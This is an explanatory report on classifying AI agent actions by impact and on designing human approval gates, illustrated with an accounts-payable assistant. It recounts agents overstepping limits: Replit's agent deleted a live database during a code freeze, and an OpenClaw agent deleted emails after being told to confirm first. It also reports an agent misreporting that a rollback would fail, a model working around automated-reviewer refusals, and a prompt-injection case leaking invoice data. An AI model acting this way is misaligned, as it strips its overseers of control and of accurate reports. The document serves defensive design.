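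Authority matters most when an action uses permissions the requester lacks, as in the confused deputy problem, or grants new permissions. An agent that gives someone access to a contract store also enables whatever that person later does there.

Almost every email is irreversible and reaches someone outside the company, but most are harmless. Reviewers can avoid flagging them all by rating each action on the worst version the software allows. If the email tool accepts any text, the worst version sends a confidential contract to a stranger. If the tool can only insert a date into a fixed sentence and send it to an address on file, the worst version contains a wrong date. The company can lower an action's impact by restricting the tool, without requiring human approval.

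### Impact, likelihood and the name of the tool

Impact is how bad a wrong action would be, and likelihood is how often the action will be wrong. *CASEL* calculates risk as $\hat{r} = \hat{p}\,\hat{c}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the estimated probability of an error and $\hat{c}$ is its estimated consequence. A £50,000 payment with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and a £100 payment with a 1 in 2 chance both have an expected loss of £50. But a company that could absorb many £100 losses might find that a single £50,000 loss seriously damages its finances for the year.

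Under *CASEL*, even an irreversible action can go ahead without a check if its estimated risk is low enough. That seems too lenient for the accounts assistant, because attackers choose cases where the estimate of likelihood is wrong, such as a forged invoice designed to look routine.

High-impact actions may be fairly rare. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls made through its public service, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, though, and an assistant that mostly handles payments and emails would probably have a higher share of irreversible calls.

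A tool's name is a poor guide to its impact. Owiredu-Ashley tested a defence that removed dangerous tools, including `send_email`, from an agent running on GPT-4o mini. The benchmark's attack success rate fell from 40% to 0%. In one run, however, the agent achieved the attacker's goal by adding the attacker's address to a calendar event. The benchmark checked only for a sent email, so it counted the run as a successful defence.

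### Eight actions of the accounts assistant

The table applies the four properties to eight actions, assuming that software outside the model enforces the limits in the first column.

| Action | Can it be undone? | Does it reach people outside? | How much does it touch? | Whose authority does it use? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the contract for one invoice | Nothing changes | No | One supplier's documents | The clerk's | Run |
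| Save a draft reply | Yes | No | One draft | The clerk's | Run |
| Email a payment date in a fixed sentence to an address on file | No | Yes | One date | The department's | Run |
| Email free text or an attachment to an outsider | No | Yes | Anything in the context | The department's | Wait for the clerk |
| Schedule a payment to an approved account, within the contract price and a daily limit | Until the payment date | Yes | One invoice | The department's | Run |
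| Schedule a payment above the contract price | Until the payment date | Yes | Up to the token's limit | The finance manager's | Wait for the finance manager |
| Pay an account that is not in the approved records | Rarely, once the money has gone | Yes | Up to the token's limit | Nobody's, until the finance manager approves the account | Forbid |
| Raise its own payment limit or connect a new tool | The setting, but not what happened in the meantime | Possibly | Every later action | The administrator's | Forbid |

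An action should wait for approval when the person asked has the authority to approve it and enough information to judge it. The finance manager can decide from an invoice whether to accept a higher price. But nobody can tell from an approval screen whether a new account number belongs to a supplier, so the software should refuse the payment unless the account is in the approved records.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, sorts agents' actions into twelve classes. One class is limited transactions, such as a trade that someone can still cancel. Another is moving funds, which the paper classes as irreversible. A scheduled payment passes from the first class to the second on its payment date, so scheduling payments a day ahead gives the company a chance to stop a bad one if someone checks the scheduled payments.

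They also want each agent to have an explicit set of prohibited actions, and they consider an agent outside its stated limits if its credentials permit anything beyond the allowed set. By that standard, a written ban on a payment isn't enough if the assistant's token still allows it.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, and SFist (2025) reports that the agent ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. The agent then told him that a rollback wouldn't restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, and he wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback had worked.

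The deletion would have counted as high-impact even before anyone knew whether the data was recoverable, because it affected an entire live database and Lemkin had explicitly withheld permission to make changes. Under rules like those in the table, software would have blocked the deletion during the freeze and required Lemkin's approval at any other time. The same command could have run without approval on a disposable test copy.

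The agent's mistake about the rollback is a good reason not to let an agent judge whether its own actions are reversible. A company should practise restoring its data beforehand and treat a deletion as permanent until the restoration has worked. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the outcome was known, 31% of the losses were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort and 40% were at least partly permanent. (People are more likely to report disasters, so these figures don't describe ordinary mistakes.)

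Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones to prevent such deletions "categorically" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). With this separation, an agent working on a development copy has no authority over live data, whereas Lemkin's directive only added text to the agent's context.

### Four hard cases

Reading private data changes nothing, so classifications based on reversibility tend to put it in the lowest class. Owiredu-Ashley gives all 14 read-only tools in the test the lowest severity. Hsu and colleagues consider a read-only agent less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, but add that access to sensitive data can raise the risk materially. In Anthropic's study, Claude gave retrieving patients' medical records an average risk of 4.4 out of 10, compared with 3.6 for deploying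 bug fixes to live web applications.

The four properties explain why some reads deserve more caution. Little can go wrong when the assistant looks up one contract that the clerk is allowed to open. But if it reads every supplier's bank details to answer a question about one invoice, it retrieves far more data than the task needs, and that data reaches the outside model provider and stays in the context for later tool calls. As Zhong and colleagues put it, an agent can't "unread" a secret. The retriever should therefore block the broad search, because a clerk who could reject only the final answer would step in too late.

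A harmless-looking command is harder to classify because its text may not reveal what it will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, which compiles a program written in Rust. If the project includes a malicious component, the build can run a hidden script that reads the user's private login key and changes the computer's settings, but an approval screen would show only a routine build command. Filters that judged commands by their wording contributed to 52 of the 290 reports.

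The definition covers the hidden script because it is based on effects, but nobody can tell from reading the command what those effects will be. Reviewers should assume that a command that runs other people's code can do anything its account can do. If that includes reading keys or changing live data, the command is high-impact. Running it in an isolated copy of the project, without keys or a network connection, would lower its impact.

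Small payments can add up to a large loss even when each is below the approval limit. Suppose the assistant may pay any approved supplier up to £500 without asking, and a dishonest supplier sends 40 false invoices for £480. Together they cost the company £19,200. A further limit of £2,000 a day for each supplier would stop the fifth payment in a day, and a monthly limit would catch a supplier who spread the invoices out. Hsu and colleagues list caps on both the size and the rate of transactions among their controls. *CASEL* keeps a running total of the estimated risk from actions that went ahead without a check. Both apply "how much it touches" to a series of actions as well as to a single call.

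The last case is an email that the assistant has permission to send, but with an attachment containing data that the recipient must not see. For example, a clerk asks the assistant to send a printing company a summary of that company's prices, and the assistant includes prices from a rival's contract. The recipient is on file and the clerk is allowed to read both contracts, so a rule that checks only the address and the clerk's permissions would allow the email.

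Waghmare and Sufi's software has a session guard for this kind of problem. Once an agent has read data, the guard treats any later call that could send data out as the most severe class, unless every destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recordings of earlier agent runs, including 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The guard would have held all 29 actions, while a simpler rule based on reading and writing would have held 18. The guard added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. But it caught the extra 11 actions only because it counted web page visits as a possible way to leak data.

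The guard would also let the price summary through if the printer's address were on the approved list, because the exception depends on where the data goes, not on what it contains. Limiting the summary to people who are allowed to read all of its sources would prevent this, because the printer isn't allowed to read its rival's contract.

### Rules by tool, argument and consequence

The simplest way to classify actions is to label each tool. An MCP server can attach four hints to a tool, which indicate whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe and whether it deals with outside systems. By default, a tool without hints is treated as one that makes destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and deals with outside systems. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a server can provide false hints, and that the risk of a tool such as `search_emails`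 depends on which other tools the agent has.

The hints differed from Waghmare and Sufi's own five-level classification for 118 of 481 tools. They were stricter for 85 and more lenient for 33. This doesn't establish how often the hints are wrong, because the classification's labels are drafts. When Sufi later reviewed 148 of the labels with help from an AI system, only 75 stayed the same, and most of the others moved to a more severe class.

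Rules based on a call's arguments can distinguish a payment of £50 from one of £50,000, or a colleague's address from a stranger's. Zhong and colleagues found that five of six major coding agents came with default rules for commands, often more than a hundred. Such rules can be too permissive. A database query that begins with `SELECT` normally just reads data, but it can also call a function that changes something. Waghmare and Sufi therefore advise lowering an action's class only when it matches a narrow form known to be safe, rather than whenever it lacks an obviously dangerous word.

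Rules that refer to tools and arguments are hard for people who don't know the software. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposals for letting users set permissions, compared them with five commercial agents and found sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and control. Classifying actions by consequence could help. A user might set one rule for spending money and another for sending information, and the software would apply them to tools from any vendor. A rule against sending information could then cover calendar invitations as well as email, as long as the software knew that the calendar tool could send them.

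### A model that labels tools by consequence

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether a language model could provide that knowledge. Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and chose 120, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people labelled each of the 120 by what it could do, how sensitive its data was and whether it affected anyone else. The labellers and the model saw only each tool's name, description and input format. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 for the test.

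The model agreed with the people on the main action for 90.0% of the 100 unseen tools, and on the full set of action labels for 69.0%. A model could correctly label a tool's main action as editing files but miss that the tool can also delete them.

Yan then simulated a rule forbidding each kind of action. Using the model's labels, the rule failed to stop 14% of the tools in a forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. This helped only a little because the model was confident about most of its mistakes, and only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

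Yan concludes that the model isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own. Besides missing some tools, it gave inconsistent action labels to five of ten difficult tools when Yan ran it ten times on each. The model also classifies a tool before seeing the arguments of any call, so it can't separate harmless uses of a general-purpose tool from dangerous ones. It also relies on tool descriptions, which a malicious server could falsify or fill with injected instructions. Yan did not test either attack.

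The chance of at least one miss grows with the number of tools, as it does with repeated attacks. If an agent had ten tools in forbidden categories and the errors were independent, the model would have about a 78% chance of missing at least one. Yan's test set was deliberately difficult, so the figure for ordinary tools would probably be lower.

The accounts assistant has so few tools that its administrator can label them by hand. A model could still suggest labels for a proposed tool, and the administrator would check them before approving the connection.

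## What human approval must do to stop a harmful action

Two of the accounts assistant's actions need human approval. A clerk must approve any email that contains free text or an attachment, and the finance manager must approve any payment above the contract price. Approval here means a decision, made before an action happens, by someone with the authority to allow that particular action. An approval gate is the software that holds the action until that person decides.

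Three other controls are easy to confuse with approval. The clearest difference is what happens when nobody responds.

| Control | What it settles | In the accounts assistant | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Whether this one action may happen now | The finance manager releases a payment of £5,400 on a £5,000 contract | The payment doesn't happen |
| Notification | Nothing | The finance manager gets a message that a payment is scheduled | The payment goes ahead |
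| Authorisation | Whether this person or program may take this kind of action at all | The accounting system accepts payments only to approved accounts | Software applies the rule without asking anyone |
| Review afterwards | Whether the action was right and what to repair | A clerk checks the bank statement on Friday | The mistake stays hidden |

A company needs both authorisation and approval. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on agents that work unattended, treats them as separate checks. Authorisation determines whether the agent may request this kind of effect, while approval confirms that a person accepted this exact effect. If a clerk clicks "approve" on a payment to an unknown account, the accounting system should still refuse it, because clerks have no authority to add payees.

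Watching an agent work and reviewing the result afterwards are useful when someone can undo the damage. In a survey of 115 software practitioners reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, and 52% said they check the result once it has finished. A developer can often restore an earlier version of a file, but a finance manager who finds a bad payment on the bank statement usually can't get the money back.

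### Five premises

The argument for approval is that a person who sees a harmful action in time will refuse it. This prevents the harm only if five things are true:

1. Software outside the model enforces the gate, so the action can't happen without approval.
2. The action that the reviewer sees is the action that the software executes.
3. The reviewer has the facts that matter.
4. The reviewer pays attention to those facts.
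5. The reviewer can refuse in practice, and the refusal holds.

Human approval also can't stop a harmful action that never triggers an approval request. For example, a rule that requires approval for emails won't stop an agent from leaking data through a calendar invitation.

A strength in one place can't make up for a weakness in another. Suppose each premise holds in 95% of the cases where the ones before it hold. The share of harmful actions that approval stops is then:

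$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

Nearly a quarter would get through, even though each part of the arrangement looks reliable when tested alone. The 95% is only an illustration, and the evidence below suggests some of the real figures are lower.

### An instruction to ask first

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, lost control of an agent that she had connected to her email inbox using the open-source framework OpenClaw (Fortune, 2026). According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she had told it to suggest what it would archive or delete and not to act until she said so, an instruction she summarized as "confirm before acting". The agent trashed and archived hundreds of messages anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was working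 on and killed its processes.

The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue thinks her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses older parts of the context to make room, and that this removed her instruction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* gives the same explanation and adds that anything stated only in the chat is likely to get lost eventually.

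The agent's account doesn't show whether compaction had removed Yue's instruction. When she asked whether it remembered the instruction, the agent replied that it did and that it had violated it. But her question had just restated the instruction, so the agent could have given that answer either way.

For a security review, it makes little difference whether the model lost the instruction or ignored it, because nothing outside the model prevented it from running the delete command. Yan cites the case as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. As a remedy, the agent wrote a rule into its memory file that it must show a plan and get explicit approval first. Text in that file survives compaction, but the rule has the same weakness as the original instruction because it works only if the model obeys it.

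A control enforced outside the agent would have protected Yue's inbox even after the instruction was lost. She could have given the agent a credential that let it read mail but not delete it. Alternatively, a program between the agent and the mail server could have held each delete request in a queue until she approved it.

Reviewers can check whether the system enforces approval by telling the agent, on a test copy, to take the action without asking. If the action goes through, approval is not enforced. Weeks of good behaviour on a small inbox couldn't have shown this, because the agent kept asking first and nobody saw what would happen when it didn't.

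### Confirmations in browser agents

A browser agent operates websites by clicking and typing, as a person would. Requiring approval for specific actions is hard because the software that carries out the clicks can have little to distinguish a click on "Buy now" from any other. Developers therefore often rely on the model to identify important steps and prompt the user to confirm them.

In 2025, OpenAI described three protections for Operator, its browser agent at the time. The model was meant to ask for confirmation before finalising actions such as a purchase or an email, and to refuse some high-risk tasks, including banking transactions. On certain sensitive sites, such as email, the user had to watch it work. Only the first protection is a request for approval. A refusal leaves the user nothing to decide, and watching requires the user to notice a mistake and step in.

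Newer models usually ask for confirmation when they should, at least in tests of this behavior. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, scored 0.98 for confirming financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communications and 0.93 for other cases. The confirmation policy is part of the instructions in the model's context, so it works only if the model follows it.

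OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a harder test, in which agents worked in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management applications. The tasks included ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. The table shows how often the agents caused harm with and without the confirmation policy.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
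|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy helped most with transactions, reducing unauthorised ones by more than 80% in Sol and both smaller GPT-5.6 models. Data exfiltration fell by only 38–52%. One likely reason is that a purchase has an obvious final step where the agent can ask for approval. Data can leak while the agent fills in a form or shares a file, and the model may not identify these actions as needing confirmation. These results are less encouraging than OpenAI's 2025 statement that explicit confirmation mitigated most of the risk of the model inadvertently leaking private data.

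The policy made much less difference to Astra, which caused fewer problems without it. Astra's rate of data exfiltration was 0.2 points higher with the policy, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI has since updated some of its alignment tests, so these figures come from the versions used at launch.

Sol had a near-perfect score for confirming payments, but in the harder test it made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 7.4% even with the policy. The two tests measure different things, but the gap suggests that the first score shouldn't be treated as a measure of safety. A model can reliably ask for approval when a payment is obvious and still miss one in a confusing situation. The model also decides whether to ask, even when a malicious web page has fooled it.

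Confirmations are therefore useful for catching honest misunderstandings, particularly about purchases, but they don't satisfy the first premise. If the accounts assistant had to use a bank's website instead of a payment service, the company would need a control at the bank, such as requiring the finance manager to release each payment from her own login.

### Binding an approval to one action

An approval gate outside the model cannot reliably stop a harmful action if the software can execute a different action from the one the user approved. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) note in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that an attacker can cause this mismatch. It can also happen without an attacker. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did something else.

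The remedy is to attach each approval to an exact action. UT Austin illustrates this with a program that publishes students' quizzes and grades, but the method works equally well for a payment:

1. The software prepares the whole action without executing it. For the accounts assistant, this means the payee, account number, amount, date and invoice number.
2. It calculates a digest of these details. A digest is a short string produced by a mathematical function, and changing even one character of the input gives a different string.
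3. It shows the details to the finance manager. If she approves, it records the digest, her identity, an expiry time and a random number that it will accept only once.
4. Immediately before the payment, it calculates the digest again and compares it with the approved one. It also checks that the approval hasn't expired and that nobody has used it before.
5. It checks that the facts behind the decision still hold. For example, the invoice must still be unpaid and the supplier's account must still be in the approved records.
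6. It executes the payment and writes a receipt, which someone can compare with the bank's own record.

If any check fails, the software stops and prepares a new request. The finance manager approved a specific payment, so even a small change to the amount needs a new decision. According to UT Austin's lecture, people also shouldn't approve a goal, such as "fix grades and notify everyone", because the agent would then choose the targets and values after the person had agreed. Approving "deal with the week's invoices" would give the accounts assistant the same freedom.

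In the lecture's example, each approval expires after 15 minutes. This is reasonable, but the method doesn't depend on the exact number. Step 5 catches changes that the developers thought to check for, and the expiry time limits how long other changes can build up. A company whose finance manager is often in meetings might allow more time and check more facts before execution.

EU rules on online payments use a similar method. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389, the payer must be able to see the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment becomes invalid if either changes. For a batch of payments, the rules tie the code to the total amount and the specified payees. Swapping the amounts owed to two suppliers would change neither the total nor the payees, so the accounts assistant's digest should cover every line of the batch.

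Reviewers should check exactly what the digest covers. If it covers only the name of an attachment, someone can replace the file's contents after the approval. If it covers the contents but the screen shows only the first page, the software will send pages the clerk never saw. For a command that runs other people's code, the digest would have to cover that code too.

Binding also does not stop an action that was already wrong when it was proposed. If the finance manager approves a payment to a criminal's account, the software will make that payment.

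### What the reviewer needs to know

Some actions look harmless because the cause of the harm lies several steps earlier. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable. To see the problem, the reviewer has to know how the agent made the file and what the user originally allowed.

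They tested how people judge such requests with four approval screens:

- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The second screen added the exact arguments of the tool call.
- The chronological log also showed the user's original restriction and every earlier step in order.
- The consequence ledger contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the result. It quoted the restriction, showed the exact action and stated their connection in a short summary, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now transfer it to the auditor. The reviewer could open the records behind this summary.

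The ledger didn't tell people whether the action broke the restriction. They had to decide that themselves.

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for a total of 960.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
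|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

People approved more than half of the unsafe requests with the conventional prompt and about a quarter with the ledger. The median decision took twice as long with the ledger. Approvals of legitimate requests fell by only six percentage points, so most of the improvement came from telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones rather than from rejecting more requests overall.

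Nearly three-quarters of the fall in unsafe approvals came from adding information. The effect of organising it is much less certain. The rate of unsafe approvals was 8.3 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, or 7.9 points lower after adjustment for differences such as the participant, the scenario and the order of the requests. The 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the data are compatible with no benefit. Hossain and colleagues also describe their analysis as exploratory. The ledger saved about five seconds per decision compared with the log, which is a reason to prefer it even if it prevents no additional mistakes.

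Results did not improve when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen, perhaps because a short summary leaves out too much of the chain.

The summary must also be correct, as it was for everyone in the user study. In practice, software can produce a correct summary only if it tracks where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues' tracker follows the same cautious rule as CaMeL's labels, so a new file inherits the recorded ancestry of everything the agent read to make it.

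In a separate test with 120 violations, the software raised an alert for 107, reported missing evidence for six and missed seven. Missing a violation could be worse than providing no summary, because a reviewer who sees a reassuring screen may stop looking. The software detected 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, but 64% when it had access to only part of what the agent did.

Despite these gaps, the same software worked well when it blocked actions without asking anyone. In 240 malicious runs with two small models, it reduced the number of runs with an unauthorised effect from 110 to 13. The number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 214 to 206 out of 240. These runs used different cases from the user study, so the results don't show whether the software did better than people. Still, there is little point in asking a person about a violation that software can already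 recognise. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases where the evidence is incomplete and showing them what is missing.

A request to approve an email from the accounts assistant should show the recipient, the full text, the documents the assistant used for any attachment and the clerk's original request. For a payment above the contract price, the finance manager needs to see the invoice, the contract price and the difference between them. These details should come from the software's records. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 63% of respondents said they sometimes doubt whether agents are doing what they claim, so an agent's description of its own action is a poor basis for approving it.

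Some facts have to come from outside the company's own files. Since October 2025, EU law has required banks in the euro area to offer a check on whether a payee's name matches the account number. A mismatch would help expose the forged invoice. Even a careful reading of the invoice couldn't do this, because the criminal wrote it.

### Attention and the ability to refuse

The volunteers who used the consequence ledger still approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests, although the relevant facts were on the screen. Some may have misunderstood those facts and others overlooked them. Half of the requests they judged were unsafe, whereas an employee who sees one bad request among hundreds has much less reason to stay alert. People who are asked too often also develop approval fatigue.

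A reviewer who notices the problem must be able to refuse. Suppose the assistant asks the finance manager to approve 30 payments together, and one looks wrong. If she can only approve or reject the whole batch, she has to either approve a suspicious payment or leave 29 suppliers unpaid. The software should let her hold one payment and release the others. It should also let her ask for more evidence before she decides.

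A refusal must still apply when the agent tries to do the same thing another way. For example, a clerk might reject an email because its attachment contains a rival's prices, only for the agent to paste the prices into the body and ask again. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. Without that distinction, the clerk has to recognise the problem each time the agent tries again in a different form.

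Models differ in how often they try to get round a refusal. OpenAI tested what its models did just after an automated reviewer had blocked an action. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited a gap in the reviewer's configuration. Astra did neither, which is encouraging, but an approval gate shouldn't depend on the model accepting a refusal. If the clerk has ruled out sending those prices to the printer, the software should record that decision and apply it to later messages.

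Often nobody is available to answer an approval request. If the finance manager is on holiday, a few hours of silence must not count as permission. The UT Austin lecture recommends that a blocked program return the reason it stopped, the state of the system and a new proposal it has prepared but not executed. The finance manager, or a deputy with the same authority, can then decide without reconstructing the whole case. The lecture also allows for an emergency route, with stronger identity checks, more logging and a review afterwards.

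People sometimes refuse an action after it has started. Yue twice told her agent to stop, in different words, and it carried on. According to Tom's Hardware, readers later told her that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, the single word "stop". A control that works only for people who know the exact wording isn't much help in an emergency. The accounts assistant should have a button that cancels its pending actions and revokes its credentials, and the clerks should practise using it.

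### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An assistant that pays suppliers' invoices probably falls outside this category, but one that also decides which customers can have credit might fall within it.

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

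- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that something is wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or a similar procedure.

These requirements cover much of what the reviewer needs to know, most of the reviewer's ability to refuse, and part of the problem of attention. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action beforehand, and nothing in it ties an approval to an action's exact arguments. A company could therefore have trained overseers and a working stop button but no approval gate. If its agent makes payments in seconds, overseers will often press the stop button too late.

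The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. UT Austin's lecture similarly suggests two-person approval for destructive actions, such as deleting data.

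The requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the high-risk uses the Act lists and a year later for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A company that buys a high-risk agent before then can still write the same requirements into its contract with the supplier, and it should add an approval gate for any action it can't reverse.

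## Approval fatigue: why people stop checking

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny that occurs when people are asked to approve many mostly harmless actions. Suppose the accounts assistant writes 60 emails a week that need a clerk's approval. In the first week, the clerk reads each email and opens the attachments. By the third week, having found nothing wrong, she glances at the supplier's name and clicks. The software still holds every email until she decides, so the control appears unchanged, but she will probably approve an email even if its attachment contains a rival's prices.

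People also approve harmful actions for reasons other than fatigue. A company that blames fatigue for every harmful approval may reduce the number of requests when it should make them clearer.

### Fatigue and its neighbours

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps repeating. It is one way approval fatigue develops, but a person can be habituated without being tired. The table compares fatigue and habituation with three other reasons a clerk might approve a bad email.

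| Problem | In the accounts assistant | A sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Approval fatigue | The clerk reads the morning's emails but not the afternoon's | She catches fewer bad emails as the requests add up |
| Habituation | She clicks as soon as the familiar box appears, even when rested | She catches more when the same request looks different |
| Automation bias | She assumes that the assistant has checked the attachment against the contract | She checks less when she believes that the software has already checked |
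| A prompt that she can't understand | She reads the whole request, but it shows only the attachment's file name | A rested person who sees a single request also misses the problem |
| A deliberate choice to accept the risk | She decides that emails to one old supplier aren't worth reading | She can explain what she stopped checking and why |

These causes can produce identical approval logs, and people don't always know which applies to them. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its work without evaluating it. One was aware of doing so and called it a problem of discipline. Another said that in a busy period, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". A third noticed only when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

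The distinction matters when a company decides who is responsible for the risk. A finance manager may reasonably decide that nobody needs to read a certain kind of email. If a tired clerk stops reading those emails, the company takes the same risk without anyone having decided to accept it.

### Studies of warnings and watchkeeping

Researchers studied this problem in browsers and phones long before agents. Hossain and colleagues summarise findings that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed a phone app, and that people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate without thinking. But a large field study of browser warnings by Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that how well the warnings worked depended strongly on their design, so people don't inevitably ignore warnings.

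*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* describes two older experiments that are often cited in discussions of approval. Between 1948 and 1950, Norman Mackworth had people watch for rare signals and found that their detection rate fell steeply within the first half hour. In a flight simulation published in 1999, Skitka and colleagues gave some participants an automated aid that occasionally failed to warn them of a problem. Those participants missed 41% of the problems, while people without the aid missed 3%.

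Skitka's result is a clear example of automation bias, because the participants with the aid relied on it to alert them. Mackworth's result applies less directly, because his watchers had to notice a signal for themselves, whereas an approval prompt interrupts the work and requires an answer. People can therefore stop reading the prompts while still answering every one.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

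The largest direct test of approval prompts for agents is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured.

Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

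The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a classifier allows or blocks each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
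|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 dangerous commands (89.6%), only six more than auto mode stopped by itself. The other 110 would still have gone through.

The testers were also worse at catching the commands that auto mode missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands that it blocked but only 5.2% of those that it allowed. If the testers and auto mode had made mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise as dangerous. Multiplying the two failure rates can therefore underestimate how often both checks will fail. Here it gives 9.5%, but both checks failed on 10.4% of the commands.

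The six extra catches might not carry over to real use either. The testers had no automated reviewer, and people who know that software has already checked a command may look at it less carefully.

### How much of the failure was fatigue

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat.

This pattern fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who click without reading may get through more prompts than careful ones, and so make up more of the group with 50 earlier prompts. The refusal rate would then fall even if nobody's attention had declined. Anthropic doesn't describe how the experimenters chose when to show the dangerous command, so it is hard to judge how much this affects the figures.

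Fatigue during the session also can't explain most of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may have picked up the habit of clicking "approve" in earlier work with agents. Others may not have understood the command, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm.

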